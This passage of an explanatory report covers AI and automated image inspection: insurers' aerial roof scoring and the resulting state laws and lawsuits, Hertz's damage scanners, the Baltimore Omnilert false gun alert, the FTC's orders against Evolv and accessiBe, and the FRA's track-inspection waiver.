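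Insurers have a reasonable case for aerial photography. Nobody has to climb onto a roof, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Residential property insurance images* (2026) notes insurers' argument that a photograph from above is less intrusive than a visit inside the home. The Insurance Council of Texas, a trade group, says an insurer can cover a large area without sending someone from house to house. Lower costs should hold down premiums, at least where insurers compete. After a hailstorm, when adjusters are scarce, pictures can also speed up payment. In Insurance Business's *Drones are winning over regulators as claims chases 'fewer touches'* (2026), a manager at a claims firm said sharper images had made drone inspections standard practice. His firm has an interest in saying so, but a low-flying drone does show far more of a roof than a satellite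 does.

People also make mistakes. An employee opened the wrong report at Nationwide, and a roofer who both inspects and repairs roofs has a reason to find damage. No public study appears to have compared inspectors and scoring models on the same roofs. Such a study would be fairly simple. Inspectors who had not seen the scores would examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged houses, with two inspectors for each roof to show how often they disagree with each other.

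Insurers could keep most of the savings and drop fewer sound houses by inspecting flagged roofs before sending nonrenewal letters. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5,000 of 100,000 insured roofs are in poor condition, and a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It will flag 4,500 bad roofs and 9,500 sound ones, a false discovery rate of about 68%. If the insurer sends letters without inspecting, about two-thirds will go to people whose roofs are sound. Inspecting every flagged house first would take 14,000 visits, compared with 100,000 to inspect every insured house.

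The insurer may have little incentive to pay for those visits. It bears the loss when the model misses a bad roof, but the homeowner bears most of the loss when the model flags a sound one. An insurer that already wants to leave a risky area loses little by acting on a false alarm.

### What state regulators expect

American states regulate insurance, and several have told insurers how to use aerial images. Pennsylvania published its notice in May 2024, after complaints about pictures that showed only discolouration or streaks. Commissioner Michael Humphreys said some of the images "barely identify the structure of the home". According to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*, insurers must physically inspect a roof to confirm damage that an aerial image supposedly shows. For policies at least 60 days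 old, they must also give specific reasons, prove that the risk has increased substantially, and let the owner fix the problem.

Connecticut took a similar position on cosmetic marks in a March 2024 notice. In February 2026, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurance Companies Evaluate Roof Risk* (2026) restated for consumers that an insurer can refuse renewal only with evidence of damage or deterioration that makes a claim more likely. The insurer must give the owner at least 60 days' written notice with a clear explanation.

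The two states differ on inspections. Connecticut's 2024 notice gives an inspection and a report from the owner's roofer as examples of safeguards for cases where the image does not show "unequivocal material damage". Those safeguards would not protect someone in Sarah Burdick's position if the neighbour's roof had an obvious hole in it. New Hampshire's February 2025 bulletin handles this case better because it requires an inspection whenever the owner contests the finding, even if the insurer believes its evidence is compelling.

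The broadest guidance is a model bulletin on AI from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work. The bulletin takes effect only in states whose insurance departments issue it. According to Carrier Management, it holds an insurer responsible for a vendor's AI and data as if they were the insurer's own. An insurer that drops a customer over a bad score therefore can't satisfy the regulator by blaming CAPE or Nearmap. The bulletin applies to AI in general, so it covers both detectors and VLMs.

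Regulators can use this guidance to ask how often images lead to nonrenewals, how old the images are and what happens when customers object. Nobody outside the insurers has those figures. The guidance is less useful to homeowners, who can cite it in a complaint to the state but usually can't sue an insurer for ignoring it.

### Which bills became law

Several states have considered giving homeowners stronger rights. By early December 2026, two of the main bills had become law, one in Georgia and one in California, but neither had taken effect.

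Georgia's House Bill 1344, which Governor Brian Kemp signed in May, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An insurer that relies on aerial or satellite images to cancel or refuse to renew a policy must send the owner date-stamped copies or explain how to get them (Rabb, *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images*, 2026). The images must be less than a year old. An earlier Georgia bill had set that limit at nine months (Georgia General Assembly, *S. B. 409*, 2026). The insurer must also explain how to appeal and give the owner 60 days to correct the problem.

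A drafting problem in the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1344* (2026) could let insurers that use only satellite images argue that its duties don't apply. Those duties arise from an "adverse underwriting decision", which the bill defines as a cancellation or nonrenewal that relies on "aerial images", and its definition of aerial images excludes satellite images. Legislators evidently intended the law to cover both, since the Georgia Senate's *President Pro Tempore Larry Walker III Highlights Consumer Protections* (2026) describes it that way. The law protects only homeowners who live in their homes, so landlords and their tenants gain nothing.

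California's SB 1301, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 27 September 2026, will apply from 2028. It entitles owners to a detailed explanation in plain language and lets them dispute it. If the dispute is about the property's condition, they can ask for an on-site inspection. If the owner can fix the problem, the insurer must give at least 120 days' notice before the policy expires and allow at least 90 days for the work. Once the insurer verifies that the repairs follow its explanation, the owner qualifies for renewal.

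SB 1301 does not require insurers to hand over aerial photographs. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1301* (2026), covers only "nonaerial imagery". This is odd because the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Ben Allen, had cited mould wrongly identified from drone footage as a reason for the bill in *Senate Approves New Guardrails for Maintaining Private Insurance Coverage*. Legislators probably expected another bill, AB 1559, to deal with aerial images.

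AB 1559 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 0 in May and cleared a Senate committee in June. CalMatters' *AB 1559* (2026) lists no action after that, and the legislative session has ended, so the bill appears to have died. For now, an owner could try another part of SB 1301, which entitles policyholders to any "property inspection reports" the insurer relied on. A vendor's roof report arguably qualifies, but insurers will probably say that analyzing a photograph with software is not an inspection.

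Hawaii's *Relating to Insurance* (2026), the most ambitious bill on AI, would have required insurers to disclose that AI was involved and, on request, to give the owner the roof score in an understandable form. It does not appear to have become law. According to DroneXL, a Massachusetts proposal would let owners see the images and their dates, and file an appeal.

| | Georgia HB 1344 | California SB 1301 | California AB 1559 | Hawaii bill |
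|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, in force from January 2027 | Law, in force from January 2028 | Apparently failed | No sign of enactment |
| Owner gets the aerial image | Yes, or instructions for access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age limit for images | 12 months | None | 180 days, unless the insurer verifies the condition | 12 months, with exceptions |
| Time to fix the problem | 60 days | At least 90 days | Until the decision takes effect | At least 60 days |
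| Inspection if the owner objects | Not among the duties Rabb lists | Yes | Yes | No, but the owner can send evidence |

Hawaii's bill would have required insurers to disclose images and AI use only when an image was the "sole basis" for a nonrenewal. It would have barred other adverse actions on that basis, but an insurer could have avoided both rules by adding a second reason, such as the age of the roof. AB 1559 would have closed this loophole by covering decisions based "in whole or in part" on an image. It would also have required a yearly notice that the insurer might photograph the property, giving owners a reason to trim trees or keep records of repairs before any dispute.

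Verisk, which compiles aerial images and builds wildfire risk models, opposed a 2025 California bill nearly identical to AB 1559, objecting to its limits on the age of images. It argued that regulators take at least 150 days to review such a model, so its images would be too old to use by the time they finished. The Assembly insurance committee thought this unlikely because the bill regulated insurers' decisions rather than Verisk's models. AB 1559 nonetheless exempted images that insurers used only to develop approved risk models. Insurance trade groups had already dropped their opposition to the earlier bill.

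An age limit on images is a crude safeguard. David Tobias, an executive at Nearmap, notes in a column quoted by Rabb that even a recent image may predate a repair. Nearmap profits when insurers buy newer images, but the point is sound, since a roofer can replace a roof the week after the plane flies over. Owners need to see the date of the image and have a way to show what has changed since.

### Claims settled from photographs

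Insurers also use photographs to decide how much to pay after damage, just as rental companies use vehicle scanners to decide how much to charge for damage. In these cases, a bad photograph can lead to an underpayment rather than a lost policy.

In January 2026, Edward and Tammy Ryan of West Virginia sued Liberty Mutual and several of its contractors over insurance claims for tornado damage to their home and five vehicles. *Couple sues Liberty Mutual, tech vendors over alleged claims underpayment scheme* (Romero, 2026) reports their allegations. They allege that one contractor, Snapsheet, appraised the vehicles remotely, promised insurers average "indemnity savings" of 15–20% in its marketing, and trained its estimators not to mention poor photo quality. They also allege that another contractor, Claim Assist, runs an AI-driven platform that scores adjusters and rewards them for closing claims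 quickly and cheaply.

Liberty Mutual first estimated the damage to the house at about $24,000. A public adjuster, who values claims for policyholders, put the replacement cost at about $160,000. However, public adjusters often earn a percentage of the payout, and the two figures may not measure the same thing, since an insurer can deduct depreciation. The marketing claim about "indemnity", meaning what insurers pay out, is also ambiguous, because a company could reduce payouts by catching inflated repair bills or by overlooking real damage.

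Snapsheet's estimators are people, and the suit's AI allegation concerns how Claim Assist manages adjusters, so the suit does not clearly allege that AI misread a photograph. The claim about photo quality still matters most for image-reading systems. An estimator who can't see the underside of a car in a blurred picture should say so, just as a VLM should abstain. If the Ryans prove that a company trained people to hide this limitation, a similar argument would work against a company that trained or instructed a model to do the same. As of mid-January, the court had not ruled on the merits.

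California legislators tried to make such disputes easier to investigate with SB 877. Recamara's *California passes three bills tightening claims and nonrenewal rules for insurers* (2026) reports that the bill would have required insurers to disclose, on request, every version of a damage estimate, who approved any changes and why. A homeowner could then have seen whether an adjuster had cut a figure produced by software or accepted it unchanged. CalMatters' *Newsom vetoes insurance-claim bills* (2026) reports that the governor rejected claims legislation sponsored by fire survivors, and SB 877 was probably among the vetoed bills.

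### When a misread photograph becomes bad faith

American insurers owe their policyholders a duty of good faith. An insurer that handles a claim in *bad faith* can owe more than the policy would have paid, including compensation for distress and, in serious cases, punitive damages. The tests vary by state, but many courts ask whether the insurer lacked a reasonable basis for refusing to pay and either knew this or recklessly ignored it.

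Under that test, one honest misreading is not bad faith. If software misses hail damage and the insurer pays once the owner sends better pictures, the owner has little to sue over. The case is much stronger if the insurer knew the photographs were too poor to show the damage, refused to send anyone to look, or ignored a contractor's report. Warnings in the vendor's manual about the software's limits could help prove what the insurer knew. As with hospitals, a high false omission rate that the insurer had measured and ignored could also help prove it.

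West Virginia law is more generous to policyholders than most states' laws. Since *Hayseeds v. State Farm* (1986), a policyholder who has to sue over a property claim and substantially wins can recover legal fees and compensation for inconvenience without proving bad faith. The Ryans could therefore recover more than the unpaid claim even if they failed to prove any scheme.

The contractors are harder to hold liable. They usually have no contract with the policyholder and so owe no contractual duty of good faith, which may be why the Ryans also allege conspiracy, fraud and negligent misrepresentation. One contractor, CCC, values vehicles that are beyond repair and states in its reports that only the insurer should rely on them. The Ryans treat this wording as proof that the valuations were not independent, but CCC can cite it to argue that the Ryans had no right to rely on its figures.

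Bad-faith law gives less protection to people who lose their policies, because an insurer can generally decline to renew for any reason that state law does not forbid. Maria Badin, a San Diego homeowner whom Liberty Mutual dropped over grainy aerial photographs, has sued on behalf of a proposed class of customers. The company refused to reinstate her after she sent proof of the roof's condition. Her lawyer, Michelle Meyers, accepts that insurers may choose their customers but objects to the reason they give: "don't lie about it". For that argument to succeed, Badin must show that the stated reason was false, and perhaps that the company knew it, so she will need to find out what the company saw in the pictures.

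### Getting the insurer's AI records

A policyholder who sues can demand relevant documents from the insurer through *discovery*, the exchange of evidence before trial. A health insurance case suggests how far discovery might extend to an insurer's use of AI. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients allege that the insurer used an AI program to deny claims without human review. UnitedHealth resisted their requests for information about the program, but a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to comply, according to *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (Bracken and Niczky, 2026). The court did not rule in that order on whether the program made mistakes.

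The two lawyers, who write for an insurance recovery blog, believe the principles apply to all kinds of insurance. They advise policyholders to ask routinely for AI chat files, company policies on AI and records of who supervised it. These materials are probably relevant if a homeowner plausibly alleges that an insurer relied on a roof score or a photo estimate, because how the insurer used the software bears directly on whether it acted reasonably.

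The health case has two features that many homeowners' cases will lack. The insurer told patients in their insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so using a program instead could break the contract. Few home policies include a promise that a person will look at the photograph. The patients also allege a practice affecting many people, which justifies broad requests for records. A court might give one homeowner the records for one roof but refuse data on thousands of others as too burdensome. The Minnesota order also does not bind other courts.

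The Lokken case involves no images, so a homeowner's lawyer would have to adapt its discovery requests. Besides the usual record of the image, the output and any threshold, the lawyer should ask for the date of the photograph and the record matching it to the address. Figures on how often inspectors overturned the software's findings would also be valuable, though the insurer may resist disclosing those most. Like Erin Ralph in the TruDi litigation, most homeowners will have to sue before they see any of this, and few will sue over a $685 inspection.

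## Automated inspection: rental cars, school gun detectors and railway track

Companies and public bodies now use machines to inspect rental cars, detect guns in schools and check railway track. A wrong bill for a scratched rental car is usually too small to sue over, but a false camera alert can lead police to search students at gunpoint, and a missed track defect can derail a train. Reducing misses usually increases false alarms, so it matters who is harmed by each kind of error.

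None of these systems is a vision-language model. Hertz's car scanners and Omnilert's gun detection software are detectors that work on camera images. Evolv's school scanners use electromagnetic sensors, and the railways' main automated system measures track with lasers.

### Hertz's scanners and the $440 scuff

Hertz began installing car scanners in autumn 2024. In April 2025 it announced a partnership with their maker, UVeye, to scan cars at airport returns, as Morris (2025) reported in *Hertz is rolling out AI-powered inspections*. The scanners photograph cars before and after a rental so that Hertz can look for new damage and charge for it, according to Jalopnik's *$440 Charge For A Wheel Scuff Raises Questions*.

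The best-known bill went to a Hertz customer called Patrick, who returned a Volkswagen to Atlanta's airport with a one-inch scuff on a rear wheel. Minutes later, Hertz billed him $440: $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and a $65 administrative fee, according to The Drive's *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage*. Frommer's reports that Hertz offered him $52 off if he accepted responsibility and paid within two days, or $32.50 off if he did so within a week.

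Patrick had trouble disputing the charge. A U.S. Senate letter (2025) from Richard Blumenthal to Hertz's chief executive says the company's chatbot could only flag a case for an employee to review later. When Patrick wrote to Hertz instead, it promised an answer within ten business days, so the seven-day discount could expire before anyone replied. Blumenthal also describes a bill for $195, made up of $80 for the repair and $115 in fees, for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had noticed. Hertz would have accepted $130 if the renter had paid within a day.

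These discounts discourage disputes because a renter who objects unsuccessfully loses the discount. If winning means paying nothing, Patrick needed at least a 12% chance of success (52 ÷ 440) to make a dispute worthwhile, without counting his time. The other renter needed a 33% chance (65 ÷ 195) and had one day to decide.

### Trivial damage and damage that was not there

Patrick's scuff was real, so a more accurate scanner would not have helped him. He disputed whether a company should charge for such a small mark, and how much. The same seems true of Adam Foley, whose $350 bill for tiny dings appears in The Drive's *Hertz AI Scanner Charges $350 for Tiny 'Dings' on Rental*. Hertz can fix this problem by changing its price list or by ignoring marks below a certain size.

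Other customers say the scanner reported dents that did not exist, according to IBTimes UK's *Hertz AI Sparks Rental Rage*. If they are right, the scanner made perception errors. The $195 bill could belong in either group, since the scanner may have found a dent that two people overlooked or mistaken a reflection for one.

Comparing photographs from before and after a rental can also make an old dent look new, if the scanner misses it the first time and detects it the second. Suppose a car has ten small old marks and each scan has a 90% chance of detecting each one. The chance that the first scan misses a given mark and the second detects it is 9% (0.1 × 0.9). If the errors are independent, about 61% of customers who caused no damage would have at least one old mark reported as new (1 − 0.91¹⁰). The true figure should be much lower, because a mark that is hard to detect once is usually hard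 to detect again, and a company can check several earlier scans before it sends a bill. Customers still need the earlier photographs of the same spot, because even a clear picture of a dent does not show when it appeared.

Blumenthal quotes UVeye's reported advertising, which promises to "detect 5X more damage than manual checks" and a sixfold increase in the value of damage found. False findings would raise both figures, so neither measures how often customers are wrongly billed. He gave Hertz until 16 September 2025 to answer ten questions, including how accurate its scanners and its employees were, how many scanner claims involved damage that an employee had not seen, and what minimum accuracy it had required from UVeye. In August 2025, Nancy Mace, who chaired a House Oversight subcommittee on technology, also asked Hertz for a briefing.

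Hertz does not appear to have published answers to either inquiry, and apparently no enforcement action or lawsuit over the scanner charges had become public by early December 2026. *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (Romjue, 2026), published in July, covers the rental industry's first open discussion of the subject. The division of work in the title is sensible, but it protects customers only if an employee makes the judgement before the bill goes out.

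In court, the rental company would normally have to prove the damage and connect it to the rental, but few disputes will get that far. Consumer-protection law is more practical because a regulator can examine thousands of bills together and check whether the fees reflect real costs. Some states also regulate the fees directly. California, for instance, has long limited administrative charges according to the cost of the repair. These rules would also apply if a VLM compared the photographs.

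### How a cancelled gun alert brought police to a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen and three other teenagers were eating chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches images from the school system's security cameras, flagged something in Allen's hand as a gun. The students' complaint gives the software's confidence as 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

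Several people then handled the alert. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The account of how Omnilert's staff handled it comes from the students' lawyers, in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

1. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, missed the error and forwarded the alert to school and police officials. The district records the alert at 7:04 p.m.
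2. Two school safety officials and a police department employee reviewed it and cancelled it by 7:06.
3. The school's principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, at 7:17.
4. The resource officer called the local police precinct because school hours were over.
5. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

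According to the complaint, many officers had their guns drawn. They ordered all four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. An officer explained only afterwards, "it's the Omnilert".

The district's trained reviewers had correctly rejected the alert within two minutes. But the notification had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district says it notifies staff outside the safety office only for their awareness, yet one of those recipients set off an armed response. The image was passed on without the reviewers' decision, and patrol officers set out in response to a report of an armed person.

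### The official review and the vendor's position

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. The office found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video image on a phone, and that someone zooming in this way could overlook the cancellation message. District staff told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the staff produced no attendance records.

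The report recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained administrators and police partners that month.

The Baltimore Banner reported soon after the incident that Omnilert and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. That describes the software fairly if its purpose is to send doubtful images to people who can reject them, but it is a weaker defence of the whole service because Omnilert's own reviewers allegedly forwarded the image too.

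Explanations of the error also differ. In Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesperson attributes it to the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general's report says the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of his hand and did not identify the bag itself as a threat. A detector outputs a location and a score but no reason, so choosing between these accounts would require running the software on altered versions of the footage.

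The report also concluded that the software showed no bias, since it analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. As with sex and chest X-rays, software that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. Only the false-alarm rate for each group would show whether this software does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students. That depends on the principal's judgement, so testing the software cannot answer it.

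According to the report, the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to police. A new alert was therefore very unlikely to be an emergency. The exact false discovery rate cannot be calculated from this figure, because some of the other alerts may have correctly identified an officer's gun. Frequent false alarms are hard to avoid in a large camera network. If each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted produced one false alarm every three years, the district would receive more than 3,000 a year.

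A principal who sees "90% confidence" on a gun alert may reasonably think the student is probably armed. But the score usually reflects how strongly the image resembles the guns in the training data, and may not account for how rarely students carry guns. Recipients would have a better idea of what to expect if the picture came with the share of past alerts that needed a police response.

### The students' lawsuit

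On 17 November 2026, the four students filed suit in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They claim that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that Omnilert provided its service negligently. They want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper rules for checking and cancelling alerts.

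*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The claim against Omnilert concerns careless service, so the students may not need to show that software is a product.

Causation will probably be the hardest part of that claim. Omnilert can argue that officials corrected its mistake within two minutes and that the principal's call, eleven minutes later, caused the search. The students can reply that a careful vendor would expect someone among 15 recipients to act on the first message, and make a cancelled image impossible to mistake for a live one. The inspector general's finding about the phone screen supports the students. But the recommendation to use the app may help Omnilert, since it suggests the company already offered a safer way to receive alerts.

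The complaint, quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, says school officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a procedure, and its safety staff followed it. The procedure may still have been inadequate, because a principal could bypass it by accident and the district could not document its training.

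A central issue for the police is what the officers knew about each student. Under the US Constitution, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone. A report of a person with a weapon may be enough, but the alert concerned an object in one student's hand, and police searched four students. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and that an alert alone never justify a stop.

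A VLM would not change these legal questions. But if a district used one as a second reviewer, the model's written description of "a student holding a handgun" could sound like independent confirmation when the model had misread the same shadow.

### The FTC's order against Evolv

Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that Baltimore's city school system agreed to pay Evolv $5.5 million for a different product, while the county's contract with Omnilert was worth $2.6 million. People walk between Evolv's scanners, which use electromagnetic fields and software to distinguish weapons from ordinary belongings. The scanners do not read images, so their mistakes are not perception errors in the sense used here, but buyers face the same problem of judging a vendor's accuracy claims.

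The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 and settled the case at the same time. The agency alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at school in 2022. When staff raised the sensitivity to catch knives, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The company's advertising had allegedly concealed this common trade-off between misses and false alarms.

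The order bars Evolv from making misleading claims about matters such as detection and false alarms, but it does not stop the company from selling scanners. It also required Evolv to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed in 2022 and 2023. Cancellation helps schools locked into several years of payments, but not students whom the scanner failed to protect or whom staff searched needlessly.

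The same legal approach would work against sellers of camera detectors or VLMs, and the FTC has also used it against a seller of website-accessibility software. If a gun detection company advertised high accuracy, the agency could compare that claim with its customers' alert logs. Baltimore County's logs would include thousands of alerts that needed no police response.

### Fewer human inspections of railway track

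US rules require railway workers to inspect most heavily used track by eye twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Railways may add automated inspections without permission, but they need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to do fewer visual ones.

The main automated system is a *track geometry measurement system*, which travels along the line and uses lasers to measure features such as the distance between the rails and their relative height. Staff can compare these measurements with a legal limit and check them again on site. No instrument can provide a similar official measurement of whether a scuff on a rental car justifies a $440 charge. However, some track hazards don't involve geometry. In 2023 the FRA listed drainage, vegetation, the condition of the ties under the rails, defective joints, and switches among the things that automated inspection cannot directly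 assess.

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for a national waiver. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025.

| | The railways' proposal | The FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Geometry measurements | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for acting on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 for a severe one | 24 hours, or at once for a severe one |
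| If defects exceed the limit | Normal inspections resume after two bad months | Normal inspections resume the next week |

A railway that uses the waiver can therefore cut visual inspections from about 104 a year to 52. The industry's plan would have cut them to 24. Workers must check every defect on site, and a qualified person must review all the data. The deadlines run from that review, which the FRA says railways must do promptly, though it sets no fixed time limit.

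To keep the waiver, a railway may have no more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles tested, counting only faults serious enough to require a lower speed class. For severe defects, which require a drop of two or more classes, the limit is 0.1 per 100 miles. One severe defect therefore puts a group of lines over the limit unless the railway tested at least 1,000 miles in that group. Railways propose their own groups and may change them only once a year. A large group can stay within the limit despite an isolated defect, but if the group exceeds the limit, every line in it returns to two visual inspections a week.

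These limits create an awkward incentive, because a machine that misses defects makes the track look better and helps the railway keep its waiver. As a partial safeguard, the FRA can run its own measuring vehicles over the same lines and compare results, and it can suspend the waiver if its inspectors' findings differ significantly from the railway's. It also prohibits railways from lowering speed limits just before a test and raising them afterwards without repairing anything.

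### The unions' objection and the court ruling

Unions objected that fewer visual inspections would make railways less safe. They submitted statements from working track inspectors, stressed the value of experienced people at switches, and questioned how well the technology had performed in trials. Twelve senators also opposed the waiver. Some of their concerns appear in a U.S. Senate letter (2025) that supports the technology but warns against relying on it too heavily.

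The railways argue that trials have already answered these concerns. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, they say safety improved in extended tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even with visual inspections cut to two a month. But the FRA's decision letter notes that several railways in the trials never went below the required number of visual inspections, so their results can show the benefit of adding automated inspections but not the effect of cutting visual ones. The FRA allowed one visual inspection a week because that was the most common frequency in the trials, and said this schedule should be used more widely before any further cut.

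Courts have so far given the unions little help. The track workers' union challenged BNSF's first test programme in the D.C. Circuit and lost (*Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT*). In 2021 BNSF asked the FRA to extend its existing waiver, which covered its route between Chicago and Los Angeles, to about 4,700 more miles of track. The FRA refused, saying that an advisory committee was working on national recommendations. A federal appeals court found that explanation inadequate in 2023, but the agency refused again.

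On 21 June 2024 the court ordered the FRA to grant the extension. Judge Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, wrote that the agency had applied the wrong test by requiring BNSF to show that the extension would improve safety. The statutory test is whether a waiver is in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". The committee had also closed without agreeing on anything, and the FRA had not explained why it now gave more weight to hazards it had already considered when granting the first waiver. Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful, but thought the majority should have shown more regard for the agency's expertise before ordering the extension.

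Under the ruling, a regulator who allows a trial and later refuses to expand it must explain the refusal with evidence and apply the right legal test. An agency that wants to remain free to approve or refuse expansion should therefore decide at the start which results would justify it. The ruling doesn't establish that machines can safely replace inspectors.

Union Pacific and BNSF began using the new railway waiver in spring 2026, followed by CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August, according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which supported the waiver. The FRA plans to consider further cuts after the first year's results, and does not appear to have published an evaluation yet. The waiver expires in December 2030.

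It would not allow a railway to replace visual inspections with a VLM that reads photographs of track, because the required system must measure track geometry to federal standards. Railways may also submit camera data. That would be a good way to test whether image-reading systems can find the broken joints and poor drainage that lasers miss, while people continue to look for them every week.

The waiver may also affect lawsuits after a derailment. Federal railway safety rules can override state negligence law, so an injured passenger might struggle to argue that a railway should have inspected twice a week when the FRA allowed it to inspect once. A claim that the railway broke a condition of the waiver, for example by leaving a defect unattended for three days, would have a much better chance.

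### Who needs a right to contest

| | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rental car scan | The renter | The rental company, or the next renter if a later scan makes the dent look new |
| School gun alert | The student whom police stop | Students and staff |
| Track measurement | The railway, which must send workers or slow its trains | Train crews, passengers and people living near the line |

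Rental companies, like insurers that score roofs, have little financial reason to reduce false alarms because customers pay for the errors. A renter who contests a charge should therefore have the right to see dated photographs of the same spot from before and after the rental, and to get an answer from an employee who can cancel it. Any discount on the charge should remain available until that employee has answered. The company already has the photographs, so this would cost it little beyond staff time.

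A student cannot contest a gun alert in the 19 minutes between the camera image and the arrival of the police, so someone else has to. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. These steps could slow the response to a real gun, but in Baltimore County the review took two minutes or less, and a dispatcher could have checked the result in seconds. Afterwards, students need the footage, the score and the message log to show who acted on what information.

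Railways can already contest false alarms effectively, because a qualified employee can reject a clearly wrong reading, such as a false gauge measurement where two rails cross. Passengers have no equivalent protection against missed defects, because they will never learn about a defect that nobody recorded. They depend on the FRA to compare railways' data with its own measurements and to publish the monthly reports and analysis it has promised.

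## AI image descriptions on websites: the accessiBe order

Blind people usually browse the web with a *screen reader*, software that reads the text on a page aloud. It can't read a picture aloud, so website owners should attach a short written description to each image, called *alternative text* or alt text. Sighted visitors rarely see this text. Many sites leave it out, and several companies sell AI that writes it automatically. A blind visitor who hears a wrong description can't check it against the image.

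In April 2025 the FTC issued a final order against accessiBe, a company that had claimed its software could make any website accessible.

### The test for alternative text

The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international standards body. Of the guidelines' three levels, laws that refer to them generally require the middle one, AA, which includes everything in the basic level, A. The level A rule on images requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", according to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*. Purely decorative images are exempt, and screen readers should skip them.

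An image's purpose depends on the page. W3C gives the example of a picture of the world used as a link, where the right text is "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site. An AI model that receives only the picture might write "a globe showing the continents", which would be true but wouldn't tell users of either site where the link goes.

A fluent description can also be false. The FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe includes a photograph of meat with the alt text "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Suppose a steakhouse has that photograph on its menu page. W3C's *Image Alternatives*, a draft page for the next version of the guidelines, describes a simple check:

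1. Remove the image. The menu loses its picture of a steak.
2. Put the text in its place. The menu now offers bread on a plate.
3. Compare the meaning. Sighted diners learn that the dish is steak, and blind diners learn that it is bread, so the text fails.

W3C's *Technique F30* similarly treats text as a failed alternative if replacing the image with it loses information or function. Automated checkers can easily detect missing text and can often spot a file name, but they will usually accept a grammatical phrase such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate." W3C warned in a 2020 draft that badly generated text can interfere with accessibility checking for this kind of reason. Blind visitors face the same difficulty, because they can tell that "img_4534 scaled" is useless but have no reason to doubt the phrase about bread.

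### What accessiBe promised and what the FTC found

Since 2019 accessiBe has sold accessWidget, a plug-in that changes how a web page works for the visitor without permanently altering the site's code. The standard plan, for sites with fewer than 1,000 pages, cost $490 a year. The company claimed that one line of code would meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately and that AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. The software would then rescan the site every 24 hours. In one video, the company promised "accurate alternative text description for images".

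The FTC's complaint doesn't identify the model that wrote the descriptions. Their style suggests an image-captioning model, a simpler forerunner of today's VLMs. The type of model makes little difference to the case, which was about advertising.

The FTC tested websites by hand and found several kinds of image failures. Some gallery pages had no alt text. A bookseller's site hid its featured books from the screen readers that blind visitors use. The alt text for a photograph of lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate was "cooked food on green ceramic plate", which got the plate's colour wrong and did not name the dish.

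Other failures did not involve reading images, so a better vision model would not have fixed them. Keyboard users could get stuck in a search box. In a mortgage calculator, a screen reader would say "text" where the page showed a down payment of 20%.

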